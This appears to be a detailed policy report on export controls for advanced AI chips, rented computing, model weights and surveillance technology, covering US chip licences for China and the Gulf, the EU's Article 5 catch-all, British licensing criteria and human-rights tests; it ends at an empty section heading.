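Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and does not determine who is a military end user under the EAR. BIS could therefore lawfully approve the sales to companies that the Defense Department had linked to the Chinese military.

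The May tables mark every approved transaction as "Approved, not shipped". Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

Deliveries then increased. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Reuters reports. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

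By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to depend less on American technology. It withheld approval for large imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but she did not explain why.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At least 300,000 of the chips approved in the May tables were AMD's, which leaves fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong, which counts as China under the EAR, is larger than that. BIS approved more buyers after May, which may account for the difference, but it has not published the later licences.

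Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc reports that two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Commerce can legally do this at the first stage, because the committee's chair does not need a majority. The other departments could have appealed, but whether they did is not public.

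Some members of Congress want more control over these decisions. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify lawmakers before AI chips go to China and would let Congress block the sales (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026).

### An approved company with an empty office

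One of the companies BIS approved was New Matrix, which planned to build H200s into AI servers. The company was 17 months old, and New York Times reporters found little evidence in China that it existed (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026). At its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, they found an unfinished room with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company.

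Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund, according to a summary of the investigation (Times of AI, *NYT*, 2026). BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping China acquire sensitive semiconductor companies (Mills, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, 2026). Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

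The newspaper had found a similar case in September. Maginfra, another approved company, had an office that appeared unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

A BIS spokesman replied that the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. His reply does not explain why BIS approved New Matrix. Nvidia's spokesman said it made "no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology".

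The evidence does not prove that New Matrix is a front, since a young company may work away from its registered address, and shared business records do not show that Wise Road controls it. But an applicant for an H200 licence must identify the parties and describe the buyer's security, and a visit to the registered address would have raised obvious questions. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

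### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are authoritarian monarchies, but neither is in D:5. When the United States extended its chip controls to them in October 2023, they therefore did not face the presumption of denial that applied to China. In 2024 US officials held up large orders for months because they feared that Chinese companies would get the chips or use their computing power.

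The Trump administration was more willing to allow sales. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies.

The licences that followed were much smaller. In September 2025 Commerce allowed Microsoft to ship the UAE chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older model. In November it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the January rule excludes from case-by-case review for China. Commerce said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting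 requirements", but gave no details.

A July 2026 rule lets the UAE government receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The rule also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI that operate in the UAE. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's investments in the United States and its help against Iran, including during the war that began in February. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment.

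BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an investment company backed by the UAE government. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. It does not show that this financial connection influenced BIS. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule.

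Supporters of the Gulf sales argue that the sales tie the region to American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, warned in 2025 that refusing to sell would push Gulf countries towards Huawei. Some evidence supports this argument. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments while seeking American chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, which it received in 2024.

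But that worked because G42 still needed Washington's approval. The UAE now has much of what it wanted, and Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Washington could restore the licence requirement, but that would be awkward once American companies had built data centres in the UAE.

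Human rights advocates object that the reviews focus on whether chips will reach China and pay little attention to what the Gulf governments may do with them at home. The UAE has used spyware against dissidents and imprisoned them for their writing. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, and Humain's chairman is the Saudi crown prince. A condition that keeps Chinese engineers away from the servers does not stop the owners from using the servers for surveillance.

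Since 2020 the EAR have allowed BIS to weigh human rights when it reviews licence applications for most controlled items, including AI chips. BIS can still do this for exports to Saudi Arabia, although Commerce has not said whether it did so for Humain. The UAE government and G42 no longer have to apply for licences, so BIS has lost its main opportunity to ask about human rights there.

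## Where control stops with rented computing, software and model weights

A company that can't get a licence to buy AI chips can often rent them. It sends data and instructions to a data centre over a network and gets back the results, such as a trained model, without possessing the hardware. Until November 2026 the EAR mostly didn't restrict these rentals, because the regulations cover the movement of items and a rented chip stays in the data centre.

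In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter of any controlled technology that a customer creates with it and downloads, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In a 2014 opinion, it said that letting foreigners use hosted software is not an export as long as they don't download the program. That opinion let online software companies grow without treating every foreign customer's use as a possible export.

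These opinions long predated the chip controls of 2022. Under the opinions and the controls together, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a single H100 but could rent thousands of them in Malaysia or Virginia. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, but ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

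### Section 744.24

Section 744.24, which the November 2026 rule added to the EAR, restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out. It does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

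Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A seller deceived by its customer therefore has a better defence than one that asked no questions.

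The section also covers changes after the sale. The EAR count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later signs up a large Chinese customer, it then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even for an owner that had no part in the original sale. The section also covers servers containing the chips, including foreign-made servers with American chips inside.

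Section 744.24 does not appear to cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can apparently still rent a large cluster in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under that section. The American government can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but the customer gets the same computing power from either.

### How much computing the threshold allows

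"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

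The B300 figure is the chip's published speed of about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, multiplied by four. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the threshold. A large AI data centre has hundreds of such racks.

A company can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. 750 of these chips could do that in about five months. The threshold is a serious obstacle to training the largest models, but not to training a model like V3. Because the limit is set in computing power, faster chips don't let a company do more within it, but better training methods do.

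To keep customers from staying under the limit by dividing their work among several sites, BIS adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Renting 700 H100s from each of two unconnected companies would apparently stay within the rule. Splitting the chips this way is less useful for training a single model, which requires them to exchange results constantly, but it works well for running a finished model for many users.

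The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. Its limits are hard to enforce, because the same chips can train both recommenders and language models, and a cloud company often can't see what its customers are running.

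Data centres that were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after 17 February 2027 may "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

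### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier data-centre projects used remotely by Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". BIS presents the new section as a logical extension of its headquarters test, which, in Hogan Lovells' summary, covers chips "destined to or for" a company based in a D:5 country. On a broad reading of that test, a Malaysian operator that bought chips to fill a Chinese customer's order was buying them "for" that customer, so the seller already needed a licence.

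Many American lawyers and politicians had understood the law differently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from offering remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, said much the same when he proposed a law to give BIS the power to control remote access.

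The data centres have the better case for ordinary rentals, since BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Their case is weaker if an operator bought a whole cluster for one Chinese customer and was little more than its nominal owner.

BIS will also have to interpret a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

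### The bills in Congress

McCormick's proposal is the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access itself, including access to chips located in the United States. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the new bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In March 2026 it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and it has not become law.

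The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It leaves BIS to decide which items and customers would need licences. The Senate version specifically mentions training AI models capable of surveillance that would undermine human rights, according to Latham & Watkins, but Section 744.24 has no such test.

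In December 2026 Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, backed adding a group of bills restricting chip sales to China to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were three bills and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. The measures under discussion in July were the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. The final text of the defence bill was not yet public on 4 December.

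Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced it in June. It might help honest companies worried about a customer, but a company that profits from ignoring misuse could continue to do so.

### Why most AI software needs no licence

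Sending a program abroad is an export, just as shipping a server is, and letting someone in another country download it usually is too. But most AI software is EAR99, because no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it. The list has no general entry for AI and generally covers software that goes with controlled equipment or performs a specific sensitive function, such as strong encryption. Face-matching software is usually in the same class as photo-editing software, though either may fall under an encryption entry if it also protects data.

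It would be hard to write an entry for facial recognition that covered only repressive uses, because the software that lets an employee into an office can also help police identify people at a demonstration. The main difference is whose photographs are in the database. BIS has proposed listing some facial recognition systems. It has also controlled a narrow kind of AI software. In January 2020 it put a temporary control on certain programs for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images. That entry described particular functions in detail, so it left out most other image software.

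A measure of computing power would not help much either. Training one common type of face-recognition network on about six million photographs takes roughly 10^19 arithmetic operations, which a single H100 could do in less than a day. A police force can train such a network without a cluster anywhere near the threshold in section 744.24, and can then run it on an ordinary server.

A seller in the United States can send face-matching software to most of the world's police forces without asking BIS for a license, although the controls on particular destinations, buyers and uses still apply.

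### Published code and open models

Published software is generally not "subject to the EAR", although special conditions apply to some encryption code. Under section 734.7, software is "published" when its maker has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. The Wassenaar control lists also exclude software in the public domain.

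This makes practical sense, since a licence requirement could hardly stop a foreign buyer from getting a program that is free online. There is also a constitutional reason. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued the US government because he needed a licence to publish his encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

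The exclusion also covers AI models whose makers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, usually without the developer's knowledge. No court has settled whether weights count as speech. They may have a weaker claim than computer code, because code can express ideas to programmers, while nobody can read billions of numbers.

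The AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), tried to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. That much training would take a little over three months on 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for some transfers. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using US technology.

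BIS's control on model weights excluded open models of any size and closed models below the threshold. BIS gave mass surveillance as one reason for the framework, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*, but the control on weights would have done little to prevent it. Training the face-recognition network described above takes about a ten-millionth of the computation that would have brought it under 4E091. A foreign police force could also have kept using a closed model through a website, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers.

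BIS never enforced 4E091, its control on model weights, and removed it when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A company that sends the weights of its best closed model abroad is now probably exporting an EAR99 item, although controls on particular buyers and uses still apply. Most developers have commercial reasons to keep those weights secret anyway.

### Three cases

Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents a cluster of 2,000 H100s in a single Malaysian data centre. Their aggregate TPP is about 31.6 million, well over the threshold, so the data centre needs a licence to start the service even if it bought the chips legally years ago. If it buys more chips for the job, a seller that knows about the laboratory needs a licence too. American ownership exempts a data centre from the separate licence requirement for Malaysia but not from section 744.24.

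If the laboratory rented 700 H100s instead, it would be below the threshold and section 744.24 would not apply. But if its own Malaysian subsidiary tried to buy the same 700 chips, the seller would need a licence and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The rules are therefore still more lenient towards renting than buying. BIS might never learn that the laboratory was renting a Malaysian company's chips, particularly if it did so through a firm that hid its ownership.

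An interior ministry that wants to find particular people in street-camera footage can download an open vision model from a public website without a licence. The Entity List and the catch-all controls don't prevent this, because they apply only to items subject to the EAR, and a published model is not. The ministry can then train the model further on its own photographs of dissidents.

If an American company writes a private version for the ministry, that version is subject to the EAR because it is not published, though it will usually be EAR99. The company may need a licence for any advanced chips it supplies.

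A police force might upload photographs to an American company's hosted AI service, which returns likely matches. Under the 2014 opinion, the company is not exporting its software, because the police never download it. Section 744.24 is unlikely to matter, since a service for one police force would rarely need hundreds of advanced chips. If the company also gives the police a program to install on their cameras, it is exporting that program, but the program is probably classified as EAR99.

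The Remote Access Security Act might let BIS require a licence for a hosted face-matching service. Latham & Watkins say the Act's powers are broad enough to cover many items besides chips. BIS would first have to write a rule for such services, and the Commerce Secretary would have to decide that their use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

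## Surveillance technology on the control lists and under human rights tests

Most face-matching software is on no control list, but several other surveillance tools are. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed the first of these entries in 2012. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had by then shown how a state could turn interception tools on its whole population, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). The members later added four more kinds of tool:

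| Agreed | Entry | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5A001.f | Phone interception equipment | Picks up calls, data or identity numbers that mobile phones send over the air |
| 2013 | 4A005, 4D004 | Tools for intrusion software | Create, deliver or control programs that secretly break into a phone or computer |
| 2013 | 5A001.j | Internet surveillance systems | Search the traffic on a large network and map who is in contact with whom |
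| 2019 | 5D001.e | Monitoring-centre software | Lets police search communications that a phone or internet company has handed over |
| 2019 | 5A004.b | Forensic extraction tools | Get past the lock on a seized device and copy its data |

The best-known phone interception device is the IMSI catcher, named after the number that identifies a mobile subscriber. It imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and transmit that number. Police can use one to find out who attended a demonstration without photographing them.

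The entry for internet surveillance covers only systems that can work on something like a country's backbone network, extract and index the content and metadata that pass through, search them by details such as a name or email address, and map people's relationships. A product that lacks any one of these capabilities is outside the entry. Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, but an operator can still learn a lot from which addresses exchange data, how often and how much.

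Monitoring-centre software runs on the police's side of an interception, so its control-list entry doesn't cover the equipment a phone company installs on its own network to comply with interception orders. An EU company needs a licence to export any listed tool outside the Union, even if the buyer has a lawful use for it.

### The dispute over intrusion software

The 2013 entry covers the systems that produce intrusion software, deliver it and control it remotely, along with related technology. It does not cover the software itself. If it did, a journalist who flew abroad with spyware on her phone would be exporting a controlled item.

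Security researchers objected because Wassenaar's definition of intrusion software also described much of their own work. It covers software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences, and that either takes or changes data or makes the device follow outside instructions. Spyware fits this definition, but so does the short program a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. The entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which could include a written account of a newly found flaw. A researcher in Boston might have needed a licence to warn a manufacturer in Seoul, leaving the manufacturer's customers exposed in the meantime.

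The argument peaked in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed to bring the entries into US law. The draft had no exception for research, and BIS planned a presumption of denial for tools that exploited "zero-day" flaws, which are still unknown to the manufacturer. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences.

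BIS shelved the draft, and American officials went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. By December 2017 the members had exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They had also narrowed the software control from anything that communicated with intrusion software to tools for its "command and control". These changes protected researchers and did little to weaken the control, since selling spyware to an interior ministry involves neither vulnerability disclosure nor incident response.

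The United States adopted the entries in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar agreed on them. BIS added a licence exception for cybersecurity exports, which generally excludes government customers in Country Group D. The United Arab Emirates left that group in July 2026, so this restriction no longer appears to apply to its ministries. Sellers still can't use the exception if they know the buyer will break into devices without their owners' permission.

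### The EU's catch-all for unlisted tools

A company can sometimes redesign a product to fall just outside a list entry, as Nvidia did with its chips. SIPRI notes that governments have also avoided listing tools with many ordinary uses because they feared disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. The EU tried to close both gaps with Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, which entered into force on 9 September 2021 (European Sources Online). Applying Article 5 does not require the agreement of Russia or any other Wassenaar member outside the EU.

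Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items, which the regulation defines as dual-use items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer or telecommunication systems. Under the Council's guidelines, "specially designed" means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's design, though not necessarily the only one. Tools for billing, marketing or network security are therefore outside the definition, even if a government could use them to watch people.

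An exporter of an unlisted cyber-surveillance item may need a licence in three situations:

- National authorities inform the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war.
- The exporter is aware, from its own checks, that the item is intended for such a use. It must then notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
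- The exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, and its member state has chosen to require a licence on suspicion alone.

Whether a sale needs a licence under Article 5 depends on the use, whatever the destination. A sale to an elected government can need one, while a sale to a dictatorship may not if there is no sign of abuse. The EU's older military catch-all, by contrast, applies mainly to countries under an arms embargo.

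Internal repression includes torture, arbitrary detention, disappearances and other major violations of human rights. A violation can be serious because it is widespread or because it does great harm to a few people. The authorities give weight to findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe, but can act without them.

The Council interprets "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. It also expects exporters to look for evidence. Warning signs include marketing that advertises covert use, reports that someone has misused a similar product, and a buyer with close ties to a government that has a record of repression. But the guidelines are not legally binding on exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out. A company can more easily say it did not know if it does only minimal checks, because a thorough investigation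 may find something it has to report.

### How member states share information

When a member state requires a licence under Article 5, it generally has to tell the other member states and the Commission which items and buyers are involved. This is meant to stop a buyer refused in one country from going to another. The other governments must give the information due consideration, but they don't have to impose the same requirement.

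If all the member states agree that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes the details in the EU's Official Journal. Exporters elsewhere in the EU should then treat a similar sale as suspect. But any one government can block publication, much as any one member can block a decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Articles 9 and 10 give governments another way to act. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items on its own, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission, which compiles and publishes the national lists.

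Article 10 lets other member states act on such a list. Suppose France lists a type of video-analysis software. A German company doesn't automatically need a licence to export it, but the German authorities can require one by informing the company that the shipment may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. This gives France some protection against buyers switching to a German supplier, while Germany still controls its own exports.

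Governments have used their national lists mainly for quantum computers, semiconductors and other advanced technology. A member state could use Article 9 to require an export licence for police face-matching software without showing that the software was designed for covert surveillance.

### Do facial recognition cameras count?

The Council's guidelines do not treat cameras alone as cyber-surveillance items. They exclude video-surveillance systems that film people in public places, including high-resolution ones, because these do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems. Facial recognition is harder to classify. Software that analyses stored video "could" be a cyber-surveillance item, and so could a complete system that combines cameras with AI, but each product must be examined to determine whether it was specially designed for covert surveillance.

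The guidelines treat surveillance as covert when the people under it cannot readily perceive it and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. Even visible cameras in a public square can be covert surveillance if the operator uses the images for a purpose that people there do not know about.

Suppose a European company supplies a system for such a square to an interior ministry that jails its critics. If the signs mention only traffic safety while the software compares every face with a list of dissidents, the surveillance is covert. Article 5 would probably cover the system if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance.

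Now suppose the ministry announces that it identifies everyone who enters the square. The surveillance is then harder to call covert, because people know about it and can stay away. But the ministry may want them to stay away. A government that watches its population openly to frighten it could therefore fall outside a control intended to prevent repression.

The design test creates another gap. A face-matching program that the company also sells to airports and banks was not made mainly for covert surveillance, even if one customer uses it for that. The company can truthfully describe the program as general-purpose and leave the ministry to connect it to the cameras. The Council's point about complete systems helps close this gap only if one exporter supplies enough of the system for the authorities to assess it as a whole.

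### American crime controls

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. The law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* describes the EU catch-all as one of the few areas where European controls go further than American ones. But the United States has had an explicit human rights control for much longer, on what it calls crime control and detection equipment.

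The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires export licences for some equipment "to promote the observance of human rights throughout the world". Items including fingerprint computers, police infrared viewers and certain shotguns need a licence for most countries outside a group of close allies, while equipment designed for executing people needs one for every destination. Separate rules cover devices made mainly for secretly intercepting communications, which BIS generally refuses to license except for communications companies and US government bodies.

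After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, the United States restricted crime control exports to China. But the rules barely covered the computers, networks and software that now run facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows*. The control list still reflects older police methods. It requires a licence on human rights grounds for computers that match fingerprints, but usually not for those that match faces.

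A country's human rights record can affect these controls. In December 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the crime control requirements for seven partner countries, including Austria, Finland and Ireland. It cited their promotion of human rights and their support against Russia.

Until 2020, the written human rights policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied mainly to crime control items. Its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended the policy to items controlled for any other reason except short supply. The amendment added no licence requirements, so sales that did not need a licence still went unreviewed.

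### What BIS proposed in 2024

On 29 July 2024, BIS published a proposal on police and security services to try to fill this gap (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The proposal grew out of a 2020 public consultation and had three main parts.

The first was a licence requirement for "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force. The term covered police, from national ministries to town forces, and private bodies performing these functions. It could include prisons, forensic laboratories and data centres, but not ordinary fire and rescue services. The requirement applied in Country Group D:5 and Group E, which contains embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism. An exporter would have needed a licence if it knew that an item on the Commerce Control List was for one of these bodies. BIS would have reviewed each application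 for an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse, and presumed denial if it found one.

The second part would have added facial recognition to the crime control entry for fingerprint equipment, and its software to a related entry. BIS described this as a narrow control on systems specially designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds. The draft entry was broader. It covered all "facial recognition systems" except those that only detect people or let a user unlock a device or enter a building, so a system for identifying suspects from individual photographs would apparently have needed a licence too.

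The police control applied only to listed items, so it would not have covered ordinary face-matching software, which was classed as EAR99. Listing the software would have closed that gap and extended controls on it to countries outside D:5, such as Saudi Arabia, where the police control did not apply.

The third part restricted Americans' work for foreign security services, such as maintaining a system, even when no American product was involved. It covered only security services that BIS had named on the Entity List with a special footnote. By then BIS had added 103 parties to that list on human rights grounds.

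BIS expected the proposal to produce fewer than 200 licence applications a year, a small number for a rule covering every police force in more than twenty countries. Either few American companies sold listed items to these forces, or BIS expected many to stop selling rather than apply.

### Whether the proposals were adopted

BIS has not adopted the proposal on police and facial recognition. Adoption seemed close in December 2024, when the Commerce Department's agenda listed the proposal at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The Trump administration took office the following month. By September 2025 the proposal was missing from the agenda highlights in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

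The proposal is also missing from a summary of the July 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which lists short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules. The Federal Register's website still labelled it a proposed rule that August. It is best described as dormant, because BIS has not adopted it and apparently has not formally withdrawn it.

The 2024 agenda also contained a separate but similar proposal, "Crime Controls for Human Rights Concerns", which has caused some confusion. This was probably the proposal to add and remove crime control items that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list as withdrawn in their summary of the 2025 agenda.

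The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published a companion proposal on the same day in July 2024 to widen controls on foreign military and intelligence bodies and on Americans' support for them. The July 2026 agenda still listed it among the rules planned for the next year. The administration has kept the proposal with the clearer link to national security and let the one about police repression lapse.

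BIS has also delayed a planned control on telecommunications surveillance systems. It had aimed to issue the control in July 2025, after discussions with foreign partners. A year later the control was a long-term action, with nothing expected for at least another 12 months.

### Britain's licensing criteria

Britain left the EU's export control system before Regulation 2021/821 took effect. It kept the previous regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), in its own law and has since amended it. British exporters therefore need licences for the tools on the Wassenaar lists, but the Article 5 catch-all does not apply in Great Britain. (It does apply in Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU rules on goods.)

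British officials assess applications against eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which ministers last revised in December 2021. Under Criterion 2, which covers human rights, the government will not grant a licence if it determines there is a "clear risk" that someone might use the items to commit or facilitate internal repression or a serious violation of the laws of war. Other criteria cover internal tensions in the destination, the buyer country's behaviour and the risk of diversion.

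The British test is stricter on paper than the American one. BIS weighs human rights against other interests, while a British minister who finds a clear risk of repression is supposed to refuse the export. But ministers decide what counts as a clear risk, and the courts mostly review how they reached the decision. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, because it had not assessed whether earlier air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The government redid its assessment and resumed licensing the following year.

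The criteria also matter only when a sale needs a licence. Since 2022 the government has been able to require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item is intended for the police, security or intelligence services of China or an embargoed country. That power would not usually cover a British company selling face-matching software to police in the Gulf.

### The 2023 code of conduct

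The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021, at the first Summit for Democracy. The initiative produced a code of conduct in March 2023. About two dozen governments endorsed the code at the start, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, was not among them.

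Governments that endorse the code commit to consider human rights when they review exports of dual-use items that could be misused for serious abuses. They also agree to share information about risks, consult companies and civil society, and encourage exporters to investigate their customers. The code does not name products or buyers, and it sets no threshold for refusing a licence.

The code is voluntary, and no body checks whether governments follow it. Most of the early signatories already considered human rights in some of their licensing decisions, so they had to change little. The code was more useful as a starting point for common rules that Russia could not block, as it can in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The 2024 American proposal would have been a substantial step toward such rules.

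### The case for a human rights test

An Associated Press investigation, republished by Fortune (2025), provides much of the evidence for a broader test. It found that American companies had designed and built much of China's surveillance state over 25 years. They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to police, government bodies and surveillance firms, despite repeated warnings from Congress. Some of it helped the authorities track and grade almost the entire Uyghur population of Xinjiang during a campaign of mass detention.

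Much of this equipment was ordinary. Biometric Update reports that Chinese police used servers and software from companies such as Dell, Oracle and Microsoft to store and analyse video and biometric data. The US Commercial Service, part of the same department as BIS, was helping American companies find security customers in China. An item-based control would have missed most sales of this equipment, because the same server could have gone to a university, but a test based on the buyer and the likely abuse could have stopped some of them.

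A human rights test also gives officials a reason to restrict a sale that poses no military threat. The chip rules might keep a powerful cluster from a Chinese police force, but only because of where the force is and who runs it. They give no reason to refuse a less powerful server to police in a friendly country who would use it to find journalists' sources.

### Objections from industry

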